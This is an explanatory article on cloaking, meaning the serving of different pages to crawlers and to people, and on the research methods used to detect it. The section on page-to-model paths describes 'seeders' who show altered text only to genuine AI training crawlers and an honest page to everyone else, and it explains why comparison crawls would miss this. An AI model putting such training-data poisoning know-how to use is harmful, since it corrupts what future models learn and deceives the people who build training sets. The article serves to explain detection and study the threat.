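# Cloaking and web pages served only to AI training crawlers

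## What cloaking is and how a server tells a crawler from a person

Cloaking is serving materially different content at one web address depending on who appears to be requesting it, usually a crawler or a person with a browser. A crawler is a program that fetches pages automatically for a search engine or an archive. The copy that a recognised crawler receives is the crawler view, and the copy that a person receives is the user view. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011), a five-month measurement of cloaking in search results, dates the term to 1999 or earlier. Cloaking came out of search engine optimisation, the trade of getting pages to rank higher. In September 2000, the search journalist Danny Sullivan wrote that every major performance-based firm he knew of in that trade used it.

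In one case from the same study, the researchers searched Google for "bethenney frankel twitter" on 3 May 2011. Frankel, an American television personality, was in the news for selling a cocktail line, so many people were searching for her name. The eighth result looked relevant. Its snippet contained the search words along with some unrelated terms, and Google's preview showed a page of text and pictures about Frankel, which the site had given to Googlebot, Google's crawler. When the researchers clicked the link on a Windows machine, the site sent their browser through a chain of redirects to a fake anti-virus page, a common scam at the time. They then requested the link using software that identified itself as Googlebot and got the site's harmless front page.

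In that last case, the researchers had copied Googlebot's name but still did not get Googlebot's page, so the server must have been checking something harder to copy. Wang and colleagues concluded that it was checking the network address.

### What a request reveals

To fetch a page, a browser or crawler sends the server a short message called a request. The server receives the text of the request and the network address it came from. A program on the server can use any of these details to choose which page to return, and each kind of cloaking is named after the detail it uses.

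The user-agent string, the text a browser or crawler sends to identify itself, is the easiest detail for a server to check. Googlebot's string contains the word "Googlebot" and the address of a Google page about it. Honest sites also use this text, for instance to send an iPad a different layout from a desktop computer. Using it to single out crawlers for special content is called user-agent cloaking. The weakness of this method is that anyone can copy the text.

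For *Understanding Website Behavior based on User Agent* (2016), Pham, Santos and Freire requested pages from 1.3 million websites under six identities, including Googlebot, the Chrome browser and an obscure research crawler called ACHE. Requests sent as Googlebot received 15,365 "forbidden" replies, compared with 4,646 for Chrome and 2,127 for ACHE. The likely reason, as the researchers suggest, is that many sites noticed that the "Googlebot" requests came from an address that did not belong to Google.

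A network address is much harder to fake than a name, because the server sends the page to that address, and a visitor who gives a false one never receives it. Choosing a page by address is called IP (Internet Protocol) cloaking. It requires knowing which addresses belong to crawlers, and cloakers can buy lists of them. *Cloak of Visibility*, a study by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, mostly Google staff, analyzed ten cloaking programs obtained through underground forums. Three of the ten came with the same commercial list, which cost $350 a year. It held 54,166 addresses, most of them belonging to the crawlers of five large search engines, and its publisher updated it twice a day.

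A site can also find out who owns an address for free by using the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of host names and addresses. In a reverse DNS check, which the search engines recommend, the site looks up the host name behind the visitor's address, then looks up that name to see whether it leads back to the same address. In Google's example, the address 66.249.66.1 leads to a name ending in googlebot.com, and that name leads back to 66.249.66.1. The second lookup matters because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, including one ending in googlebot.com, but only Google can make a googlebot.com name lead back to that address.

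Google (2006) preferred this check to a public list of its crawler's IP addresses. It had changed the addresses a couple of years earlier and struggled to alert site owners who had written the old ones into their settings. Google now publishes lists as well. Search Engine Roundtable's *Googlebot's IP Addresses In JSON File Officially From Google* reports that when asked why, Google's John Mueller said lists were easier for some sites and the old risks around cloaking had "mostly gone away". Both methods are meant to help honest sites turn away impostors, but cloakers can also use them to identify Google's crawler reliably. When Wang and colleagues tested 20,000 cloaked URLs from their 2011 data, more than half used reverse DNS lookups to pick out Google.

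Browsers also normally report the referrer, the page on which the visitor clicked a link. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) describes a page that spammers had planted on a University of Virginia website. Crawlers got keyword-stuffed text, and people who clicked through from a search result got a page of drug advertisements. Anyone who typed the address directly got a false "page not found" message. Other spam pages told such visitors that the host had already deleted the page for abuse. People who arrive without a search are rarely customers, and quite often they are spam investigators or the owners of the hacked site. Some servers also read the search words in the referrer, because investigators use queries that ordinary searchers seldom type, such as a search restricted to one site.

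A site can also identify returning visitors by storing a small file (a cookie) in the browser or keeping a record of their addresses. In repeat cloaking, the site shows the scam on the first visit and a harmless page on every later one, so a victim who goes back to collect evidence finds nothing wrong.

Cloaking with JavaScript, the language of the small programs that run inside web pages, works differently. The server can send everyone the same file, so it does not have to recognise who is visiting. The file contains plain text and a script that rewrites the page or sends the browser elsewhere. A crawler that does not run scripts reads the text, while a person's browser runs the script and shows something else. Wang and Ma count this as cloaking, even though both visitors receive the same file, because they end up with different pages. The trick fails against a crawler that runs scripts.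 According to *Dynamic rendering as a workaround*, a Google guide for site owners, Google's search system now runs scripts, with some limitations, but other search engines may not.

Cloaking programs combine these signals. The table shows how many of the six most sophisticated programs that Invernizzi and colleagues examined could test each signal.

| Signal | What it tells the server | Programs that test it (of 6) |
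|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The name the visiting software gives | 6 |
| Network address | Whether the visitor is on a list of known crawlers | 6 |
| Referrer | Whether the visitor clicked a search result | 6 |
| Reverse DNS | Which organisation the address belongs to | 4 |
| Location | Which country the visitor is in | 4 |
| JavaScript | Whether the visitor runs scripts | 3 |
| Search words | What the visitor was looking for | 2 |
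| Order of actions | Whether the visitor moves through the page as a person would | 2 |

All six could test the name, the address and the referrer, so a tester has to get several details right at once to see what a real customer sees.

### When a difference counts as cloaking

Two copies of a page can differ for ordinary reasons. Sites adjust their layout for small screens, show prices in the local currency and greet returning customers by name. A news site may update its front page between two fetches a minute apart.

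Of the pages Pham and colleagues requested, about 717,000 loaded without error for all six identities. About 201,000 of these, more than a quarter, returned content of differing lengths. That is far too many for all of them to be deceptive, and even a one-byte difference counted. The researchers also fetched each page only once per identity unless a request failed, so they could not distinguish pages that serve crawlers different content from pages that change on every visit, for example because they rotate their advertisements.

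Wu and Davison's *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* proposed the term "syntactic cloaking" for every case in which a site sends crawlers different content from what it sends people, and "semantic cloaking" for those cases in which the difference in meaning is likely to deceive a search engine's ranking. In their example, a page that sells iPods gives people a copy about iPods, while the crawler's copy also lists brands of digital cameras and laptops and includes phrases like "cheap plane ticket".

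Wu and Davison checked about 1,000 cloaked pages by hand, and many of the differences they describe were harmless. Some sites add a session identifier, a code that tells one visitor from another, to the links they send to people but leave it out for crawlers. This helps the search engine, which might otherwise register the page as changed on every visit. Other sites leave advertising links out of the crawler's copy, which helps ranking systems because they would otherwise count paid links as genuine endorsements of the pages they lead to.

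Wu and Davison cite an earlier paper by Perkins, who argued that any page chosen by user agent is spam whatever it contains, because the purpose is always to influence the ranking. The session identifiers are a fairly good counterexample, and Google, like Wu and Davison, does not treat all such pages as spam. It defines cloaking as showing users and search engines different content "with the intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users". A newspaper may show Googlebot the full text of an article that other visitors must pay for, provided that subscribers get the same text. A site that depends heavily on JavaScript may send crawlers a simplified version without scripts, as long as the content is similar. A site that shows people a page about cats and crawlers a page about dogs is cloaking.

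Google's definition depends on intent, which nobody can determine directly by comparing two files. An investigator can instead examine how the files differ and ask who benefits from the difference.

Google's definition also ties cloaking to search. PPC Land reported in *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) that on 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies, including the one on cloaking, apply to AI-generated answers in its search results. If a site altered a page only for crawlers that collect AI training data, its search rankings would not change and human visitors would still get a truthful page, so on a literal reading of Google's wording this would not be cloaking. It would still be syntactic cloaking, and if the altered text was meant to deceive whoever builds the training set, it would also be semantic cloaking in a slightly wider sense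 than Wu and Davison had in mind.

### From page to search result, and from page to model

A search engine handles a page in four steps: crawl, index, rank and click. The crawler fetches a copy. The engine enters the words of that copy in its index and ranks the page against others whenever someone searches. Farooq (2019), in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, describes ranking as a mixture of relevance, meaning how well the text matches the query, and importance, which depends on how many other pages link to it. A classic measure of relevance adds up a score for each query word t that appears on the page:

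relevance = sum over t of TF(t) × IDF(t)

TF, the term frequency, is the share of the page's words that are t. If "ipod" makes up 15 of the 30 words on a page, its TF is 0.5. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is larger when fewer pages on the web contain t. A spammer can't influence IDF, but can raise TF by repeating a word or match more queries by adding words. Either method produces a page that no customer would want to read. Spammers originally used cloaking because the text that ranks best differs from the text that sells best. This probably also explains the unrelated terms in the Frankel snippet.

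In the last step, the person clicks the search result and their browser fetches the page again from the live site. The server therefore gets two requests, one from the crawler and later one from the person. A search cloaker needs both, the first to get the page found through search and the second to sell the visitor something or scam them.

The path into an AI model also starts with a crawl. A training crawler collects the page, either directly for an AI company, as OpenAI's GPTBot does, or for a public archive, as CCBot does for the nonprofit Common Crawl. The copy goes into storage, and a curation pipeline later extracts the text, filters out what looks worthless and removes duplicates. The remaining text joins a training set, and training adjusts the model to predict such text better. When someone asks the model a question, the answer draws on what the model learned in training, and no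 browser goes back to the page.

(Many AI systems also use retrieval fetchers, bots that fetch or index pages so that the system can use them when answering a question. That path is closer to search, since the page's content can reach the person within seconds, often with a link to the source.)

A seeder is someone who publishes text to influence what future models believe or how they behave. Seeders benefit from what the crawler stores, whereas search cloakers benefit from what the person sees.

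The standard way to expose cloaking is to compare what a crawler receives with what a user receives. Wang and colleagues explain why a search cloaker can hardly escape this comparison, even one who recognises Google by its address and detects every imitation. The cloaker still has to send something to a researcher posing as Googlebot. Sending the scam would expose it to security crawlers and the site's owner, and sending the keyword page would defeat the purpose of identifying the real Googlebot. That leaves a harmless page, as in the Frankel case, but that page looks nothing like the scam that ordinary visitors get. The researchers never need to see Google's copy, because the cloaker must show the scam to the public to earn anything from it.

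A seeder, by contrast, can show users an ordinary, honest page for as long as the site exists, and can serve that same page to an imitation crawler that connects from the wrong IP address. Comparing the two copies then reveals no difference. The altered text goes only to the real training crawler, so the only copy outside the seeder's server is in the crawler operator's storage.

A page meant for a training set has to be in place only when the crawler fetches it, so the seeder can also remove the altered version the same day. Search cloakers have to keep cloaking for as long as they want customers, and Wang and colleagues found that over 80% of the cloaked pages they followed were still cloaked after seven days.

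## How comparing several copies of a page exposes cloaking

The simplest test for cloaking is to request a page twice, once with a crawler's user-agent string and once with a browser's, and compare the copies. This is the most basic form of comparison crawl, which fetches the same address under two or more identities and measures how much the copies differ. If the copies match, the site is probably not choosing its pages by user agent. A difference is much less conclusive, because many pages change by themselves. Wu and Davison give the example of a college homepage that features a different professor each time it loads. They also cite a study from 2000 in which about 20% of web pages changed on every visit and about 40% changed within a week.

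### Allowing for pages that change by themselves

In a 2005 workshop paper, Wu and Davison proposed fetching each page more than once under the same identity. Two copies fetched as a crawler show how much the page changes by itself. A difference between the crawler's copy and the browser's copy counts as a sign of cloaking only if it is larger than the difference between the two crawler copies.

Here is an invented example with two very short pages, one from a kettle shop and one from a news site. The shop adds popular search words to the copy it sends to crawlers. The news site sends everyone the same page but keeps changing its stories. The two rounds of fetches are a day apart.

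| Fetch | Words on the kettle shop's page | Words on the news site's page |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler, first day | kettle, steel, price, Monday, casino, flights, ringtones | news, weather, sport, election, flood |
| Browser, first day | kettle, steel, price, Monday, basket | news, weather, sport, election, strike |
| Crawler, second day | kettle, steel, price, Tuesday, casino, flights, ringtones | news, weather, sport, budget, storm |
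| Browser, second day | kettle, steel, price, Tuesday, basket | news, weather, sport, budget, trial |

The simple test compares the first two rows. Four words appear in only one of the shop's copies (casino, flights, ringtones and basket), and two words appear in only one of the news site's copies (flood and strike), so the test flags both pages. The shop's two crawler copies differ by two words, Monday and Tuesday, while the news site's differ by four. Subtracting these differences gives the shop an excess of 4 − 2 = 2 words and the news site 2 − 4 = −2, so only the shop still looks suspicious.

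Real pages are much longer and noisier, so the method needs a threshold. Wu and Davison tried it on 250,000 pages and found an excess of at least one word on 23,475 of them. They sorted these by the size of the excess and checked samples by hand. With a threshold of 40 words, 58% of the flagged pages were cloaking (the method's precision), and the method caught 67% of the cloaking pages (its recall). Raising the threshold improved precision but lowered recall.

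Comparing four copies gave better results. This method counts the words that appear in both crawler copies and neither browser copy, or the reverse. In the example, it counts four words for the shop and none for the news site. "Monday" and "Tuesday" aren't counted because each appears on only one day. The idea is that a cloaking site sends consistent content to each kind of visitor, while ordinary changes rarely separate the crawler copies from the browser copies.

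Wu and Davison applied this method to 47,170 pages that Google returned for popular searches. With a threshold of eight words, precision was about 90% and recall about 88%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because they come from a different set of pages. *A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods* (Ghiam and Nemaney Pour, 2012) reports that the two experiments estimated the rate of cloaking at 3% in the first set and 9% in the second.

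Most of that 9% was not clearly deceptive. Wu and Davison took 100 of the flagged pages at random and judged 33 to be manipulating search rankings and 35 to be acceptable. They could not decide about the other 32. Some sites, for instance, sent browsers a login page but sent crawlers the full text.

Their 2006 paper addressed the question of deception and also avoided fetching every page four times. The method starts with a filter that needs only one crawler copy and one browser copy of each page. A page passes if the crawler's copy contains enough words that the browser's copy lacks, and Wu and Davison set the threshold at three. They reasoned that spammers add keywords for many popular searches, so a page with only one or two extra words is hardly worth cloaking. The system fetches the other two copies only for pages that pass.

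A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, then decides whether the page is deceptive. Wu and Davison built theirs from 1,285 hand-labelled pages, using 162 measurements of each page's words and links and of the differences between its copies. Many of the most useful measurements concerned the response header, technical information that the server sends before the page and that readers never see. Spammers were filling it with keywords for crawlers.

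Wu and Davison ran the system on 4.4 million pages listed in the Open Directory Project, a large web directory. The filter kept about 365,000 of them and the classifier flagged 46,806. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that the directory contained about 51,800 deceptive pages, a little over 1% of the total. The correction is rough because it is based on a hand-checked sample with only 52 deceptive pages.

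With only two copies of each page, the classifier's precision on the sample fell from 91.5% to 77%, while its recall rose from 83% to 90%. This makes the two-copy version a poor choice for a search engine that penalises cloaking, since nearly a quarter of the pages it flagged would not be cloaked.

### Where cloaking pays

Chellapilla and Chickering, in *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability*, used four copies of each page to find out which searches attract cloakers. They used Microsoft's records to select the 5,000 most frequent searches and the 5,000 that earned the most advertising revenue, then collected up to 200 results for each search from each of three search engines.

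Their measure allows for the length of a page. The difference D between two copies is the number of words that appear in only one of them, divided by the total number of words in both, with repeated words counted each time. If C1 and C2 are the crawler copies and B1 and B2 the browser copies, the cloaking score is

S = min(D(C1,B1), D(C2,B2)) / max(D(C1,C2), D(B1,B2))

The numerator is the smaller of the two differences between identities, and the denominator is the larger of the two differences within an identity. Both choices favour the site by lowering its score. For the kettle shop, the crawler and browser copies differ by 4 words out of 12 on both days, or 0.33. The two browser copies differ by 2 words out of 10, or 0.2, which is more than the two crawler copies differ. The shop therefore scores 0.33 / 0.2, or about 1.7. The news site scores 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5.

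When Chellapilla and Chickering looked for the best threshold, it turned out to be zero. In other words, they did best by flagging every page whose crawler and browser copies differed on both occasions, however much the page also changed by itself. Of the pages flagged in this way, 73.1% were spam for the popular searches and 98.5% for the lucrative ones. So for lucrative searches the careful allowance for ordinary change added almost nothing, and knowing which search had led to the page was more useful. (They labelled pages as spam or not spam, though, so a spam page that changed constantly without cloaking would also have counted as a success.)

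They estimated that cloaked spam made up about 6% of the results for popular searches and just under 10% of the results for lucrative ones. These are averages, and the cloaking was spread very unevenly across searches. The 2% of searches with the most cloaking had about ten times as much of it in their results as the other 98%.

### Borrowing a user's browser

These studies all imitated the crawler by copying its name. Wu and Davison's requests came from university and commercial addresses that did not belong to Google, so a site that checked addresses could treat them all as ordinary visitors. Wu and Davison acknowledged this and called their counts a lower bound.

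A search engine has the opposite problem. It already has the copy served to the real crawler, but it can't easily get the one served to users, because cloakers keep lists of its IP addresses. The computer scientist Marc Najork proposed a solution in Hewlett Packard's *System and method for identifying cloaked web servers*, a patent filed in January 2002 and granted in June 2005. The search engine would get the user's copy from users themselves, through a toolbar in their browsers.

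When someone with the toolbar runs a search, the engine's reply includes the URL of a page to check. The toolbar fetches that page from the user's own computer, reduces it to a short fingerprint and sends the fingerprint back. The engine fetches the same page under its crawler's usual name, from an IP address that cloakers can recognise, and compares the fingerprints. In the patent's example, a fingerprint has eight parts, and two pages count as very similar if at least six parts match.

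This approach works against cloaking by address because both visitors are genuine. Wu and Davison objected that it might still mistake fast-changing pages for cloaked ones. The patent partly anticipates this problem. The fingerprints need not match exactly, and in some versions the engine waits for several consistent results before it changes how it classifies a server. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that they had seen no evidence of anyone using the approach.

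### How Dagger detected cloaking

Wang and colleagues' system, Dagger, used the snippets that search engines print under each result, because the researchers had neither a toolbar on users' machines nor an address belonging to Google. A snippet contains a few fragments of the page that match the search. The engine takes these from the copy its crawler collected, so the snippet publicly shows part of what the real crawler saw.

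Dagger first collected search terms that cloakers were likely to target. Every four hours it gathered trending terms from Google, Alexa and Twitter, and related terms from Google's autocomplete service. Once a day it ran a fixed list of 230 pharmaceutical terms. It submitted the terms to Google, Yahoo and Bing and took the top 100 results for each term. After Dagger removed duplicates and sites known to be good, a round of trending searches left roughly 15,000 addresses per engine to check.

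It then fetched each address three times. The first request imitated a person using Internet Explorer on Windows who had clicked the search result, because some sites, like those Wang and Ma described, check the referrer. The second imitated Googlebot. The third imitated a person who had not clicked a search result, as the site's owner might. The first two copies were enough to detect cloaking, and the third showed which signal the site was using. In one measurement, about 35% of the cloaked results depended on the user agent alone. Most of those sites were not malicious, although many used forbidden methods to rank higher. The sites that also checked the referrer were nearly always malicious.

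After discarding the 4% or so of addresses that returned errors, Dagger put the user and crawler copies through three tests.

The first test used text shingling, a quick way to find near-duplicates. A hash function turns many short stretches of each copy's text into compact signatures, and the program checks how many signatures the two copies share. Changing one sentence alters only the signatures of the stretches that overlap it. If the two sets of signatures differed by 10% or less, Dagger treated the copies as the same and dropped the page. This test removed nearly 90% of addresses.

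The second test compared the user's copy with the snippet. Dagger split the snippet into fragments and searched for each one in the text of the user's copy. The score was the share of the snippet's words that were in missing fragments. If a snippet has three fragments of ten words each and the user's copy contains only one of them, the score is 20/30, or 0.67. Scores range from 0, when the user's copy contains every fragment, to 1, when it contains none. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.33, which means that a third of the snippet is missing, but they inconsistently describe it as a difference of more than two thirds. The test removed 56% of the pages that had reached it.

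A page that wasn't cloaked could still fail both tests if it had changed since the search engine's visit. The third test therefore compared the structure of the two copies, meaning the HTML tags that mark out headings, paragraphs, tables and so on. A blog that gets new text every day seldom gets a new layout. The idea came from the researcher Jun-Lin Lin, and Ghiam and Nemaney Pour report that his comparisons of tags had better precision and recall than comparisons of words or links. Dagger calculated the share of tags that did not match over the whole page, calculated it again level by level through the page's nested structure, and added the two results to get a score from 0 to 2. It labelled pages that scored above 0.66 as cloaked, and most cloaked pages scored more than 1.

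Wu and Davison had measured a page's ordinary changes by fetching it again, whereas Dagger used the snippet and the layout to rule out such changes. This made Dagger fast enough to run every few hours, so Wang and colleagues could follow cloaked pages over time.

They checked samples of the flagged pages by hand. On Google, 29 of 317 were false positives (9.1%), and on Yahoo, 9 of 75 (12%). The false positives all did send users and crawlers different content, but for harmless reasons, such as requiring people to log in. As in Wu and Davison's sample, the measurement correctly detected the difference but did not establish the motive.

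Dagger also missed some cloaking. A handful of sites examined the visiting browser closely enough to refuse Dagger's imitation of one, a problem that Invernizzi and colleagues at Google later took up. Dagger did not run scripts either. It could still see a difference when the server sent users a redirecting script and crawlers a page of keywords, but not running scripts is a serious weakness when the server sends everyone the same file. *A Comprehensive Approach to Undermining Search Result Poisoning* (Wang, 2014) describes a later trick called iframe cloaking, which uses a frame that loads one page inside another. A person who clicked the search result saw a counterfeit Louis Vuitton shop, while a crawler that did not render the page, as a browser does, got text stuffed with keywords.

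### What Dagger found

Between 1 March and 1 August 2011, Dagger crawled over 47 million search results. The table shows the average share it found to be cloaked. The figures for trending terms run up to 4 May.

| Search engine | Trending terms | Pharmaceutical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.11% | 9.4% |
| Yahoo | 0.84% | 7.7% |
| Bing | 0.25% | 4.0% |

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found large groups of linked spam pages in Google's and Yahoo's results but not in Bing's, and concluded that cloakers were mostly not targeting Bing. Bing's low figures therefore may not mean that it was better at detecting cloaking.

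The gap between the two kinds of search probably exists because a trending term is popular for only a few days, which gives spammers little time to push a page up the rankings. For trending searches on Google, a cloaked result was 4.7 times as likely to be in positions 91 to 100 as in the top ten. People search for the same drugs every year, and cloaked pharmaceutical results were spread evenly over the top 100. Cloaking rates also varied widely between search terms. For "viagra 50mg canada", 61% of Google's results were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median pharmaceutical term.

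This agrees with Chellapilla and Chickering's finding that cloaking is concentrated in searches that lead to sales. None of these percentages describes the web as a whole, because the researchers in each study looked where they expected to find cloaking, and their results depended heavily on the searches they chose.

Cloaked results dropped out of the rankings quickly. For trending searches on Google, nearly 40% left the top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of results in general. Another 25% of the cloaked results left over the next six days. Those for pharmaceutical searches lasted longer, with about 30% gone after two days, compared with 45% for trending searches. For both kinds of search, cloaked results lasted longer on Yahoo than on Google. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a page had dropped because the search engine detected the cloaking or because the page's other tricks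 had stopped working. Most cloaked results kept their place for at least 12 hours, which the researchers thought was probably long enough to make money.

### Why sites that checked addresses were still exposed

Dagger's imitation Googlebot connected from an IP address outside Google's network, and many cloakers detected this. To measure how many, Wang and colleagues fetched a sample of 20,000 cloaked URLs a fourth time, through Google Translate. The service fetches pages from Google's own network, so these requests passed a reverse DNS check. More than half of the sites made that check.

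Dagger still detected every one of them, because they had to show users the scam. But the sample seems to have consisted of pages that Dagger had already identified as cloaked, which would exclude any it had missed. The experiment does show that a researcher without a Google address can catch a great many sites that check for one.

Because the kettle shop has no scam to show visitors, it could escape Dagger by checking IP addresses and showing the extra keywords only to the real Googlebot, as a seeder with an honest public page could. The shingling test would then discard the page as a duplicate before the snippet test could reveal that Google had seen something else.

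In *Cloaker Catcher*, Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) returned to collecting evidence from users' own machines, much as Najork had proposed, arguing that existing approaches could not detect cloaking by address. That claim is too sweeping for Dagger, which caught thousands of scams that checked addresses, but it is fair for a site like the shop. Catching that kind of cloaking requires comparing a user's copy with the search engine's own.

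## How search engines disguised their crawlers

A search engine can also get the user's copy of a page by sending a second crawler that looks like an ordinary visitor in its software, network address and behaviour. Microsoft ran such a disguised crawl in 2007, and website owners soon recognised it.

Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Reports That Issues With Their Live Search Cloaking Detection System Have Been Fixed* reports that Microsoft looked for cloaking with a bot that did not identify itself as MSNbot, the company's usual crawler. The bot fetched pages as if it had clicked on a search result, and Microsoft compared its copies with MSNbot's. Site owners were puzzled because its visits appeared to come from searches unrelated to their pages, including searches for drugs and pornography. The bot inflated their visitor counts, and at first it also downloaded advertisements, which distorted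 their advertising reports. After some owners blocked it, a Microsoft representative warned that blocking could keep a site out of the search index, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Live Search's Strange Spam-Like Referrals Are Official Tests* (2007).

One webmaster quoted in that report pointed out that the visits came from Microsoft's own IP addresses, so a cloaker who recognised MSNbot by its address could recognise the disguised bot too. Microsoft's *Bing and cloaking detection* (2007) lists fixes for the advertising reports, the traffic and the odd search words, but none for the addresses. When Search Engine Land asked whether the tool had reduced spam, Microsoft replied that spam had fallen since a broader update that autumn, which doesn't show what the tool contributed.

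Google has said less about its own checks. According to Search Engine Land, Google engineer Matt Cutts said the company looked for cloaking both automatically and by hand. PPC Land's *Googlebot is not a program* reports that Google's teams fetch pages through a shared system and can choose the user-agent string for each request. Google could therefore easily crawl under another name, but this is not evidence that it does so to catch cloakers.

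Invernizzi and colleagues describe a disguised crawl in much more detail. For their 2016 study, they built a research system and had an agreement with Google to fetch web pages through its internal network. They do not say whether Google's search engine ever used the system.

### What the disguise had to defeat

The researchers first examined ten cloaking programs, which cost between $167 and $13,188, to find out what cloakers could detect. Some were plugins for WordPress, a common publishing system, and others were modified web servers.

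Three of the programs used the $350 list of crawler addresses. Its publisher let customers send back the address and request headers of every visitor to their sites. The publisher could then look for new crawlers across all those sites at once.

A fourth program came with a different list of more than 51 million addresses belonging to 122 organisations and individuals, including 30 security companies, 42 hosting providers and universities such as MIT and Rutgers. MIT accounts for many of the addresses because it controlled an unusually large block. The two lists shared only two address ranges, both belonging to Google. Invernizzi and colleagues concluded that the $350 list was for people manipulating search results and the larger list was for hiding from security companies and researchers.

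If an address was not on a list, four of the programs searched its host name for words such as "google" and "yahoo". Some then added the address to their own list so that they could identify the crawler on every later visit. One program made an exception for Google Translate, on the assumption that a person had probably asked for the translation. The others did not, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues could use Translate to test for reverse DNS checks.

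Changing a crawler's address was not enough, because the cloaking programs also checked visitors' behaviour. Two could turn away anyone who returned to a page within 24 hours, and two could require a click. For the click test, the server set a cookie on the first page, and the visitor had to follow a link within a few minutes to reach the scam. Crawlers tend to fail this test because they queue new links and fetch them later, perhaps from another machine.

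The programs' detection methods had many gaps. Most of the programs did not block the major proxy services, which pass on requests from other people's computers. The researchers' own crawler visited sites that used the $350 list, and the list's publisher never identified it. The programs also did not check many features known to identify a browser, such as its fonts, screen size and order of request headers. Invernizzi and colleagues suggest that the developers had no reason to add harder tests while the simple ones worked.

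### Eleven kinds of visitor

The researchers' system requested each page under 11 profiles. Each profile combined a type of software, a user-agent string, a network and a way of arriving at the page.

| Visitor | Profiles | Software | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly Googlebot | 3 | A simple fetching program, desktop Chrome and mobile Chrome | Google's internal network |
| A browser in a data centre | 6 | The same three, each with and without a referrer from a Google search | Google's cloud service |
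| A person at home | 1 | Desktop Chrome, with a referrer | The researchers' home connections |
| A person on a phone | 1 | Mobile Chrome, with a referrer | AT&T and Verizon |

The simple program did not run scripts or load images, but the Chrome profiles did both. They also waited a few seconds after a page had loaded, then clicked on its largest element in case the site required a click. The system deleted all cookies between fetches so that a site could not use them to recognise a returning visitor.

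Imitating a click on a search result took more care. Real browsers follow complicated rules about when to send a referrer, so a site might notice a crawler that simply wrote a false one into its request. The system instead opened a Google search page, inserted a link to the target along with suitable search words, and clicked the link. It chose those words by first fetching the target page as Googlebot and taking the three most frequent ones, since spammers fill the crawler's copy with words they expect customers to search for.

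Each profile fetched each page three times, which makes 33 fetches per address. The whole study needed over 7 million.

### Measuring the differences

To compare this many copies quickly, the system used simhash, which reduces a document to a fingerprint of 64 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The program first removes spaces and punctuation, then cuts the text into overlapping strings of four characters, so "handbag" gives "hand", "andb", "ndba" and "dbag". It converts each string into 64 bits. Each bit of the fingerprint takes the most common value at that position across all the strings, so the first bit is 1 if more strings have a 1 than a 0 in the first position.

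Similar documents share most of their strings, so most of the votes have the same result. The difference between two documents is measured by the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their fingerprints differ. It is 0 for identical documents and around 32 for unrelated ones.

For collections of things, such as the images on a page, the system used Jaccard similarity. This is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of different items in both sets together:

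J(A,B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The difference is 1 − J(A,B), which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The researchers calculated it for images, page layout elements and the network requests each visit triggered.

They also used the same measure to compare copies by topic. A program assigned each copy up to ten topics, based on which words tend to occur together. Two copies of a football page might report different matches and have hardly a sentence in common, but still have the same topics. A neural network did the same for screenshots, to catch pages that conveyed their message in pictures. Another measure counted the pixels that differed between two screenshots.

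A large difference could still come from a page that changes on every visit. The system therefore calculated the average difference between the three copies that one profile had received, and used it to adjust the difference between profiles:

ratio = difference between two profiles / average difference within one profile

In an invented example that compares only images, a shop selling counterfeit handbags sends Googlebot a harmless fashion article and sends people its catalogue. A news site treats everyone alike but shows new photographs on each visit.

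| | Handbag shop | News site |
|---|---|---|
| Images in each of Googlebot's copies | Logo, catwalk, model and a new advertisement each time | Logo and three new photographs each time |
| Images in the home user's copy | Logo and three handbags | Logo and three more new photographs |
| Difference between the profiles | 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 | 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 |
| Average difference within Googlebot's copies | 1 − 3/5 = 0.40 | 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 |
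| Ratio | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The two sites look equally suspicious until the ratio accounts for their ordinary changes. Chellapilla and Chickering's cloaking score worked similarly, but they looked for a single threshold. Invernizzi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize which combinations of differences, ratios and other data, such as the number of different domains the 33 fetches ended on, indicated cloaking.

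### How accurate it was

The researchers used 94,946 labelled addresses for the classifier. Of these, 75,079 came from a list of the million most popular websites, which the researchers assumed to be honest. The other 19,867 were counterfeit shops from an earlier study of sites that cloaked against Googlebot. The researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on nine tenths of the addresses and tested it on the rest. It was right 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest sites.

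It also missed 18% of the cloaked shops. These misses had little effect on the overall accuracy because most sites in the data were honest. A program that labelled every site honest would have been 79% accurate. The researchers could have caught more shops by accepting more false alarms.

Both error rates are probably somewhat too high, because some of the labels were wrong. A few of the popular sites carried advertisements that did cloak, probably without the site owners' knowledge, and many of the counterfeit shops did not cloak. The system also made real errors. It did not ensure that all 33 fetches happened close together, so some honest pages changed between fetches. It also sometimes mistook a "checking your browser" page from the security company Cloudflare for a sign of cloaking.

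Even a false positive rate of 0.9% would be a problem on the wider web. Suppose 100 pages out of 10,000 are cloaked and the classifier performs as it did in the test. It would find 82 of the cloaked pages and wrongly flag about 89 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the pages it flagged would not be cloaked. The system is much more useful where cloaking is common.

The most informative sign was a script that sent the visitor to another domain. About 42% of the cloaked addresses had one, compared with 0.6% of those that weren't cloaked. Among the comparisons between copies, page layout worked best on its own for catching cloaked sites. Yet removing only layout hurt the classifier least, presumably because the other measures picked up most of the same differences. Removing screenshots made it miss the most cloaked sites.

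### Which profiles mattered

Fetching each page 33 times takes a lot of resources, so Invernizzi and colleagues tested how many profiles they could drop by repeatedly removing the one whose loss hurt performance least. The system still performed acceptably without the phone on a mobile network. Removing more profiles doubled the share of cloaked sites it missed, but false alarms stayed fairly rare even with only three profiles left: a desktop browser, a mobile browser and Googlebot, running from Google's own addresses and its cloud service. Any further cut doubled the false alarms, so the researchers described these three as the minimum.

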